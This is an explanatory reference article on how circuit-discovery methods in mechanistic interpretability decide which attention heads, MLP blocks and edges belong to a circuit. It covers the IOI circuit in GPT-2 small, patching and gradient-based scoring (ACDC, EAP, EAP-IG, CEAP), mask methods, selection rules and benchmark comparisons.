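# Uncertain and disputed membership of components in neural network circuits

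## What it means for a component to belong to a circuit

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research, researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms a person can follow. Much of this work on language models is circuit analysis, in which a researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and searches the network for a small set of internal parts that produces it. The parts are called components, and the set is called a circuit. A component is a member of the circuit if the researcher counts it as part of the set.

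Researchers determine whether a component belongs to a circuit by experiment, and the result depends on how they design the experiment. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They acknowledge that its contents vary with how one divides up the network, selects connections and measures success. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, and from other models of at most a few billion parameters. It is unclear how far this evidence applies to the much larger systems now in use.

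### The network as a graph

A language model such as GPT-2 small takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, the logit, for every token that might come next. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token position, 768 of them in GPT-2 small. Each list starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer in turn reads from the lists and adds its results to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to later layers through the stream, which does no processing itself.

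GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and the components of each are twelve attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Only the attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value separately from the residual stream. It compares the position's query with the keys from that position and all earlier ones, and gives more weight (attention) to positions whose keys match better. It then mixes the values from those positions according to their weights, transforms the result and adds it to the stream. The MLP block processes each position on its own, passing the contents of the stream through a hidden layer of neurons and adding the result back.

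Because the stream is a sum, each component's input is the original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can treat each term in this sum as a separate connection, even between distant layers, and change one term without changing the others. They represent the network this way as a computational graph. Its nodes are the components, and an edge runs from one component to each later component that reads its output.

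The list of candidates for membership in a circuit depends on how the analyst draws the model as a graph. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, or 156 components. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) gives 158 nodes, which fits if the input and output are also counted. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives 32,491 edges. That total counts three inputs for every head, one each for query, key and value, so that 31,320 edges run into the heads, 1,014 into the MLP blocks and 157 into the output. With a single input per head, the same network would have 11,611 edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of graph as a separate step in circuit research. The researcher first chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, then chooses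 the level of detail, which may be as coarse as heads and MLP blocks or as fine as single neurons at single token positions, and only then starts removing unnecessary parts.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

The simplest way to test whether a component matters is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many prompts, and measures how the model's prediction changes. Zero is the cruder choice because later components may depend on the component's usual level of output, so setting it to zero can disrupt them even if the component contributed nothing specific to the task.

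Ablation also removes all of a component's contributions together. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". A component could matter to the completion because it registers that the text is in English, that the sentence states a fact, or that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablation does not separate these. Activation patching separates them by replacing the component's output with the value it takes on another, carefully chosen input. If that input is "The Louvre is in", only the landmark differs, so only components that deal with the landmark should show an effect.

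A patching experiment has three runs. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task, which has since become the field's usual test case.

1. In the clean run the model processes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", for which the right continuation is "Mary". The researcher stores the output of every component.
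2. In the corrupted run the model processes a version that lacks the relevant information. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", after which "John" and "Mary" are about equally likely.
3. In the patched run the model processes one of the two sentences again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component with its value from the other run and lets everything after it recompute.

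Noising overwrites a component's value in the clean run with its value from the corrupted run, which shows whether the component is necessary to the behaviour. Denoising does the reverse, which shows whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Researchers usually measure success on IOI by the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences and scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

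To test a whole circuit, researchers patch everything outside it. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean sentence. Each edge in the circuit carries the earlier component's output from this run, which corrupted inputs further back may have altered. Every other edge carries the earlier component's output from a run on the corrupted sentence. The result is the same as the ordinary model's on the clean sentence if the circuit includes every edge, and on the corrupted sentence if it includes none. A circuit is faithful to the extent that the model's performance is preserved under this patching. Hanna and colleagues measure faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance and b and b′ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted inputs, so 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the performance.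 Some circuits are smaller. For a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the automatic method of Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

The rest of the network still supplies corrupted or average values during this procedure, so "the circuit alone" slightly overstates what is being tested. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, point out that circuits typically fail to reproduce the behaviour if everything outside them supplies zeros instead.

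### The IOI circuit

A person could solve the IOI task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does something close to this, and that 26 of its attention heads perform most of the computation.

They found these heads by working backwards from the output using path patching. In this form of activation patching, a head's changed output directly reaches only a chosen set of later components, which excludes any influence through other heads. They first looked for heads with a direct effect on the logits. Patching three heads in the last layers sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching two others there raised it. They then looked for the heads that shape the queries of the first three, then for the heads that feed those, and so on down to the early layers. In the table,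 a label such as 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role that Wang and colleagues assign to it |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the attention of the name movers away from the repeated name, the subject (S) |
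| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition by a second route, through the previous-token heads |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying of the name when the name movers are out of action |

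The negative heads are the two whose removal improves the model's performance on the task. Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads keep the model from being too confident, and so from incurring a high loss in training when it is wrong. They found the backup heads while checking whether the circuit was missing any members. They removed all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. A new search then found other heads that had begun to do the copying.

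The evidence for membership is not equally strong for all 26 heads. The case for the name movers is strong, because each of them, when fed a name, pushes that name into the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The case is weaker for heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which *Interpretability in the Wild* describes as "fuzzy" because their attention is spread over tokens that have no obvious part in the mechanism. The backup heads are the eight that had no other role and an effect above 2%. The paper calls this selection arbitrary but adds that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. These eight also behave differently from one another: four resemble the name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour the repeated name. The abstract in the paper's conference listing gives a total of 28 heads rather than 26, in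 the same seven classes.

Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks in place throughout, so they classified these blocks as neither members nor non-members of the circuit. Removing one block at a time did little harm, except for the first, whose removal reversed the model's preference between the names. Removing all the other blocks together also reversed it. The 26-head circuit therefore does not show that the other 118 heads and all 12 MLP blocks are irrelevant. Membership also applies only at particular token positions. A duplicate-token head, for example, belongs to the circuit at the second "John" and is given its average value elsewhere. The circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

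### Three criteria, three tests of membership

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit. Here M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference that either achieves, with everything outside C ablated when the circuit is measured. They ablated components by substituting average values over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar but not the identity of the names or the fact that one name is repeated.

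Faithfulness requires a small gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, between the model's score and the circuit's. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's score of 3.56. This tests the set as a whole and does not show whether any individual head belongs. A naive circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads, two induction heads and one duplicate-token head has only thirteen heads and a gap of 0.1, so half of the published circuit could be removed without making it less faithful.

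Completeness is the criterion that puts the backup heads in the circuit. The circuit must behave like the model both intact and after damage: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, where the backslash means "without". The authors motivate this with a model that contains two identical mechanisms in parallel, either of which is enough. A circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful, but if that one is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works as before. A component outside the circuit therefore has a claim to membership if its contribution shows up after others are removed. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Random subsets and subsets consisting of a whole class of heads showed no serious discrepancy. A greedy search, which builds K one head at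 a time to make the discrepancy as large as it can, found one of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. By the authors' own test, the circuit is missing something, but the sets found by the search give little hint of what it is because they mix heads from several classes.

Minimality requires that, for each component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other members such that removing v after K makes a large difference, measured by |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|. All 26 heads pass, but the threshold is only 1% of the original logit difference. Backup head 9.0 passes because removing it after the name movers and the negative heads lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. Increases count too, so negative head 10.7 passes because removing it after its partner raises the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. More surprisingly, name mover 9.6 also passes through an increase. Removing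 it after the other two name movers raises the logit difference slightly, from 1.91 to 2.11.

The criteria can therefore give different results for the same head. A backup head is unnecessary for faithfulness, required for completeness, and acceptable under minimality if one chooses K carefully. Not all later researchers use all three criteria. Hanna and colleagues describe the usual notion of a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model, a definition that would exclude a component that does nothing in the intact model. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda say that much of the literature, including their own work, does not claim to have found the smallest set. Two papers may thus list different components for the same behaviour without either being wrong.

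### Three reasons why membership can be unclear

Three different situations look like uncertainty about membership. This grouping is editorial and not established in the literature, and a single case may involve more than one situation.

A component's membership may be uncertain because there is too little data. Every effect in a patching experiment is an average over a sample of prompts, and for a marginal component the average is small. A shift of 0.04 in the logit difference, like that of head 9.0, could easily vanish or change sign in a small sample. The question still has a definite answer, which is the effect over all prompts of the relevant kind, and the remedy is to run more prompts.

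Whether a component belongs to a circuit may depend on how the researcher poses the question, in which case testing more prompts will not settle it. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component C is active only if both A and B are. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Restoring only one of them does not bring the behaviour back, so denoising identifies neither. If C needs only one of the two, denoising identifies both and noising identifies neither. Both experiments are sound, but they answer different questions. The choice of corrupted sentence also matters, since patching finds only the components that respond to whatever differs between the two prompts. The required level of faithfulness matters too. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 small further and then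 looked for IOI circuits of increasing size. Among the sizes tried, 1,000 edges sufficed for 85% faithfulness, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. The choice between an 85% and a 95% threshold therefore determines whether about 15,000 edges count as part of the circuit. Such disagreements often disappear once researchers state the question exactly.

Finally, even with ample data and a fixed question, several answers may satisfy all the stated criteria equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. The model with two parallel mechanisms is an example if faithfulness is the only criterion, since either mechanism satisfies it. Chen and colleagues report a real case, two subgraphs of GPT-2 that both solve IOI perfectly but share only 4.1% of their combined edges. Researchers cannot choose between such candidates by collecting a larger sample or stating the same question more carefully.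 They have to add a further criterion or report that the membership of most of these edges has no single answer.

The backup name movers fall under all three descriptions. Their individual effects are small, so sampling can change which heads near the 2% threshold make the list. Their importance depends on whether it is measured in the intact model or the damaged one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component until the primary heads are removed. The exact choice of eight barely alters the circuit's behaviour, so other choices would also have worked.

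When repeated extractions give different circuits, it is not always obvious whether the cause is sampling noise, which a larger sample would reduce, or the lack of a unique circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and repeated each extraction three times under the same conditions. The repeats gave different edges, but the resulting circuits did the task about equally well. The researchers concluded that the method was drawing from a class of valid subgraphs and that there was no unique circuit to find.

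## How membership scores are calculated

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit discovery as usually having two stages. A method first scores every component or edge for its importance to the behaviour, then selects the ones that make up the circuit. Because selection turns continuous scores into yes-or-no membership, an edge can be left out either because its score is wrong or because its score falls just below the cut-off.

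### The exact patching score

Most methods start from the effect of patching one component or edge while leaving the rest of the model alone. Let x be the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted prompt, and Y(x) the metric (for example the logit difference) on an ordinary run of x. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score of a component or edge e as the metric in the patched run minus the metric in the clean run:

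S(e) = Y(x; e ← x′) − Y(x)

The arrow means that e takes its value from the run on x′. If the score is negative, corrupting e hurts the behaviour, so e normally helps it. If the score is positive, e normally works against the behaviour, as the negative name movers do in IOI.

This is the noising score. The denoising score starts from the corrupted run and restores one part of it:

Y(x′; e ← x) − Y(x′)

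Here a positive score indicates a helpful component. If a component's contribution simply adds to the others, the two scores have the same size and opposite signs, but this no longer holds when components interact. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a behaviour needs both A and B, and the metric is 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent. Noising A then gives 0 − 1 = −1, while denoising A gives 0 − 0 = 0. Papers do not always make clear which score they use. Méloux and colleagues write in a footnote that the main automatic methods commonly measure restoration, but the papers that introduced those methods define their scores by corrupting parts of a clean run.

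This score applies to a single pair of prompts. For a whole behaviour, Méloux and colleagues use the expected value of S(e) over all relevant pairs, which researchers estimate by averaging over a finite dataset. Averaging can completely hide an edge's effect. For example, an edge that helps by 1 on half the prompts and hurts by 1 on the other half has an average score of 0.

The exact score also takes a lot of computation. Méloux and colleagues count two forward passes (complete runs of the model) for each edge on each prompt pair. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and a dataset of 1,000 IOI sentences, that is about 65 million runs.

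### Pruning edges one at a time

The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), combines scoring and selection. It compares predictions by their KL divergence, a measure that is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The researcher chooses a threshold τ, and the algorithm then works backwards through the graph:

1. It starts with the full graph and sorts the nodes from the output back to the input.
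2. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn and temporarily replaces one edge's value with the value from the corrupted prompt. Edges that it removed earlier stay corrupted.
3. It measures how much this raises the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph. If the rise is less than τ, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.
4. When it has tried every edge into a node, it moves on to the next node.

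An edge's score in ACDC is its effect in the graph that remains when the edge is tested, which may differ from its effect in the intact model. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, removing the first one tested has no effect, and the second then becomes necessary. Conmy and colleagues test later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, and in one of their experiments the order changed the result.

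The threshold τ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ at 0.05, the algorithm can remove an edge that raises the divergence from 0.30 to 0.34, then another that raises it to 0.38. It also removes any edge whose corruption brings the predictions closer to the full model's, because the change in divergence is then negative and falls below any positive threshold.

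### Estimating the score from gradients

ACDC still needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates the scores of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which are the rates at which the metric changes as each activation changes slightly. If a is an edge's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted one, then

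S(e) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂Y/∂a, with the gradient taken on the clean prompt.

Activations are lists of numbers, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For an edge from component u to component v, the first factor is the change in u's output and the second is the gradient at v's input. All edges leaving u share the first factor, and all edges entering v share the second. Once the three passes have stored these lists, computing even 32,491 scores takes only multiplication and addition.

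The estimate extends a straight line from the clean run, so it is accurate only if the metric responds roughly in proportion to the change. Syed and colleagues checked this on a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates matched exact patching weakly, with an R² of 0.27, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact scores. For the worst outliers, the metric changed quickly near the clean value and then levelled off, so the gradient at the clean end overstated the effect.

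Even so, EAP recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. EAP can select the right edges even if the sizes of its scores are wrong, as long as important edges score higher than unimportant ones. The comparison treated circuits that people had found by hand as correct, though Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits are imperfect. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains, which did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

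EAP can also make the opposite error and miss a real effect. Suppose a component's activation is a single number a, which is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, and the metric is min(a, 1). The exact score is min(0, 1) − min(3, 1) = −1. But the metric is flat at a = 3, so its gradient there is 0 and EAP gives (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. With KL divergence as the metric, this happens to every edge, because the divergence of the clean run from itself is 0, its lowest possible value, and all gradients are 0 at a minimum. EAP therefore needs a different metric, such as the logit difference.

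### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues deal with vanishing gradients by borrowing integrated gradients (IG), a technique for finding which input tokens matter to a prediction. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts. It takes the lists of numbers that encode the tokens at the model's input and moves in m equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, computing the gradient at each step. The score is the total change in activation times the average gradient:

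EAP-IG(e) = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂Y/∂a, where the k-th gradient is taken at the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m.

In the example, if a rises evenly from 0 to 3 along this path, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct effect size of 1. That result assumes many steps, but Hanna and colleagues use five, which here would sample the gradient at a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first sample has a gradient of 1, so the estimate falls to 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

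Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Circuits based on exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because that metric's gradient is not zero on a blended prompt.

Other variants choose the points differently. EAP-IG-activations interpolates between the clean and corrupted activations inside the model, which takes more computation because the work grows with the number of layers. Another variant, which Méloux and colleagues call clean-corrupted, averages the gradients at the two endpoints only. In the example, these gradients are 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5 and the estimated effect is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is 50% larger than the true effect.

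### Conductance and the order of scores

EAP-IG gives every step along the path the same weight, although a component's activation may change much more in some steps than in others. If a in the example rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path and from 1 to 3 over the second, the exact effect is still 1. But the gradient is now 1 for half of the path, so integrated gradients gives 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

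Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct this by using conductance, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves while that gradient applies. Their method is called CEAP (conductance-based EAP). For a single activation a, with α running from 0 at the corrupted prompt to 1 at the clean one, the score is

CEAP(a) = ∫₀¹ (∂Y/∂a)(da/dα) dα

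A computer approximates this integral in K steps, where aₖ is the activation at the k-th point:

- CEAP: Σₖ (∂Y/∂a)ₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)
- EAP-IG: Σₖ (∂Y/∂a)ₖ × (a_K − a₀)/K

Both sums run from k = 0 to K − 1, and an edge's score is the total of the results for all the numbers it carries. In the uneven example, CEAP gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1. The path here runs from corrupted to clean, so the score has the opposite sign from the noising score, but this does not affect a selection that ranks edges by absolute value.

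Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation. Suppose a quantity is a sum of separate branches, and the contribution f_b of branch b changes by Δf_b between the corrupted and the clean prompt. A scoring rule preserves order if one branch has a larger absolute score than another exactly when it has a larger |Δf_b|. Since |Δf_b| is the size of the effect of patching branch b, such a rule ranks branches in the same order as exact patching. Conductance has this property because it adds up the branch's gradient times each small change in its activation, and this sum equals Δf_b whatever route the activation takes.

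Integrated gradients lacks the property, as a counterexample with two branches shows. The first branch's activation moves by 5/3 in total, rising by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three equal stretches of the path. Its gradient is 1 on the outer stretches and 0 in the middle, so it truly contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. The second branch's activation moves evenly by 3 with a constant gradient of 1/3, and contributes 1. Integrated gradients scores the first branch 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 and the second 3 × 1/3 = 1, which puts them in the wrong order. (The paper prints both scores three times too large, as 10/3 and 3, but this does not alter the order.)

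The guarantee covers sums of separate branches. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers mix the branches. Wu and colleagues found no consistent advantage in faithfulness over EAP-IG, even with 200 steps for both methods. They attribute this to patching everything outside the circuit, which moves the activations off the path on which the scores were based. They claim greater stability when the prompts change as the practical benefit.

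### How the choice of estimator changes membership

The effect on membership appears when a second component competes with the first for a place in the circuit. Let the metric be min(a, 1) + b, where a rises evenly from 0 to 3 as before and b rises from 0 to 1.2. The metric is linear in b, so the second component's gradient is the same everywhere and every estimator scores it correctly.

| Estimator | Size of score for a | Size of score for b | Ranked first |
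|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 | 1.2 | b |
| EAP (clean gradient) | 0 | 1.2 | b |
| EAP-IG, many steps | 1 | 1.2 | b |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 0.6 | 1.2 | b |
| Gradients at the two endpoints | 1.5 | 1.2 | a |
| CEAP, many steps | 1 | 1.2 | b |

If the circuit is limited to one component, that component is a under the endpoint average and b under every other estimator. If the circuit instead includes every component with a score above 0.8, a is a member under exact patching, CEAP, the endpoint average and EAP-IG with many steps, but not under EAP or five-step EAP-IG. The model, prompts and metric are the same in every case. The exact score gives the correct answer to this disagreement, whereas choosing between noising and denoising changes the question. A researcher can therefore recompute the exact score for the few edges near the cut-off, even when doing so for every edge would take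 too much compute.

### Learning membership directly

Mask methods optimise the membership of all edges together, whereas the patching and gradient scores above treat each edge separately. Each edge gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and passes on a blend of its clean and corrupted values, fully clean at 1 and fully corrupted at 0. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the masks so that they stay small and the predictions stay close to the full model's. The researcher then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older method, Subnetwork Probing, to find circuits in this way.

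Chen and colleagues describe two later methods of this type. Edge Pruning gives the edges it removes their values from corrupted inputs, or average values. DiscoGP gives them zeros, because it looks for a subgraph that can perform the task without any help from the rest of the network. In DiscoGP each edge e has an adjustable number lₑ, and training computes its mask as

sₑ = σ((lₑ + noise)/T)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a low value of T pushes most masks towards 0 or 1. The model runs with the rounded mask, but training calculates gradients as if the mask had not been rounded, because rounding has no useful gradient. The training loss includes a sparsity term, the average of σ(lₑ) over all edges, and a larger weight on this term gives a smaller circuit. Chen and colleagues add a penalty for reusing edges from circuits they have already found.

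Rounding during training matters because a mask between 0 and 1 can preserve a component's full effect while reducing the sparsity penalty. With the earlier metric min(a, 1) and a = 3 on the clean prompt, a mask of 1/3 sets a to 1, which gives the full effect at a third of the penalty. An optimiser free to choose any value would therefore tend to settle there, and rounding afterwards would turn 1/3 into 0 and remove a component that accounts for the whole behaviour.

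In DiscoGP, σ(lₑ) is the probability that the noisy mask lands above one half in a given training step. It reflects a balance between fidelity and sparsity on one dataset, and a different sparsity weight would change it without any new evidence about the model. A final mask of 0.9 therefore does not mean 90% confidence that the edge belongs to the circuit.

### From scores to members

Other methods need a separate rule to decide from the scores which edges belong to the circuit. The simplest is a threshold, which includes every edge whose score exceeds a fixed value. Another is an edge budget, which includes the n edges with the highest scores. Under a budget, an edge's membership depends on the other edges' scores as well as its own, so a budget of 1,000 edges can exclude the edge ranked 1,001st even if its score is almost the same as that of the edge ranked 1,000th. Hanna and colleagues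 tried budgets from 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if none of the smaller circuits was faithful.

High-scoring edges may also fail to form a connected path from the input to the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit with a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges. They then remove any node with no incoming or no outgoing edges, and repeat until no such nodes remain. This step can remove a high-scoring edge because its neighbouring edges were not selected. Wu and colleagues set a limit of 826 edges for two subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and this clean-up left circuits of 712 and 754 edges.

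The rule must also specify how to treat edges that hurt performance. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, which keeps those with a strong negative effect. They point out that ranking by signed score, with helpful edges first, would give a circuit that performs better but leaves out parts of the mechanism. For IOI, this choice determines whether the negative name movers are members.

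Arad and colleagues describe an entry to their competition, by Nikankin and colleagues, that changes only this second stage. Nikankin's team noticed that the same edge could get a positive score on some prompts and a negative one on others, so they recalculated the scores on many resampled versions of the training data and discarded edges whose sign was inconsistent. They then filled a fixed share of the budget with the most helpful edges and the rest with the edges that had the largest absolute scores. They also replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which optimises the whole selection at once.

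### How the methods compare

The standard comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which tests methods on the same prompts and models. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA), and grade-school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

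To avoid depending on one cut-off, the benchmark measures circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, with 1 again meaning full recovery. The benchmark computes two areas:

- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk, where higher is better
- CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk, where 0 is best

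A circuit that omits harmful components can outperform the full model, giving an f above 1. This raises CPR but counts as an error in CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task.

Circuits with more than 50% of the edges also account for half of each area, while circuits with less than 2%, the size researchers usually study, account for only a fiftieth. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in CMD could therefore reflect a large gap between small circuits or a trivial gap between large ones.

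In the original comparison, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both measures, but no method was best on every task. On Llama's multiple-choice task, plain EAP had a better CMD than EAP-IG (0.09 against 0.14). Methods that select whole nodes usually had poor CMD scores, probably because selecting a node includes all its outgoing edges. Uniform Gradient Sampling, a mask method, matched EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small but was worse on Qwen's multiple-choice task (0.20 against 0.08). These results are in some tension with the view of Chen and colleagues that optimisation-based methods tend to outperform the rest, although the original comparison did not include DiscoGP or Edge Pruning.

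Exact edge patching had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small but the worst of any edge-level causal method on the same task in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran the method on fewer examples because it is slow, and even an exact score for one edge may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

In November 2025 Arad and colleagues reported the results of a competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight new methods. The table covers the three model-task combinations on which the strongest ensemble ran. That ensemble, from Mondorf and colleagues, averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a form of Edge Pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. The sign-filtering method is by Nikankin and colleagues. Each cell gives CMD first and CPR second.

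| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Sign filtering | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

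The ensemble has the highest CPR in all three columns, but there is no evidence for it on the larger models. Sign filtering was tested on more of the benchmark and generally had strong CMD scores, but it did badly on Llama's multiple-choice task, scoring 0.45 where EAP-IG scored 0.14. A third entry, which scores whole paths from input to output, did well on IOI in GPT-2 small but badly in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57. Results on GPT-2 small alone are evidently a poor guide to which method will work elsewhere.

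Good scores on these tasks show that a method's circuits behave like the model, not that each edge in them is a true member. The benchmark tests membership only on InterpBench, a small model trained to solve IOI with a known circuit. There, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score about 0.5. Mueller and colleagues report 0.81 for EAP-IG with activations, 0.73 for EAP and 0.71 for EAP-IG with inputs. Exact edge patching scored only 0.28, so it tended to rank false edges above true ones.

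Work from 2026 has added new scoring methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the benchmark to test RelP, which changes how the backward pass calculates gradients and can replace integrated gradients for scoring nodes or edges. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, use neither gradients nor patching. They run two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model, each on its own, and use the difference between the resulting activations as a direction. A component scores highly if its output moves along that direction when the prompt changes from one about France to one about Italy. They report CPR and CMD results comparable to those of gradient-based methods in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on their own datasets with their own measure of faithfulness, so their results cannot be ranked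 against the scores in the table.

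## How the intervention, metric and cut-off change the answer

A patching score, even when computed exactly, applies only to the value that the researcher patches in. Replacing a component's value with zero, an average or its value on another prompt can produce three different scores, and all three can be correct. Whether the component counts as part of the circuit then also depends on the metric and the cut-off.

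### What each replacement value tests

A component's output on a task usually has a part that stays the same on every prompt and a part that varies. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation and activation patching (also called resample ablation) change only the part that varies, provided that the replacement values come from prompts of the same task. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that does the least damage on average.

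Suppose a task has two equally common answers, A and B. Component q outputs 1 when A is right and −1 when B is right. Component p outputs 2 on every prompt and amplifies q, so the model's score for A minus its score for B is p × q. The right answer always outscores the wrong one by a margin of 2. The table shows how much of that margin the model loses when a researcher replaces one component.

| Replacement value | Loss from replacing p | Loss from replacing q |
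|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 2 |
| Mean over the task | 0 | 2 |
| Value from a random prompt of the task | 0 | 2 on average (0 or 4) |
| Value from a prompt with the other answer | 0 | 4 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 2 |

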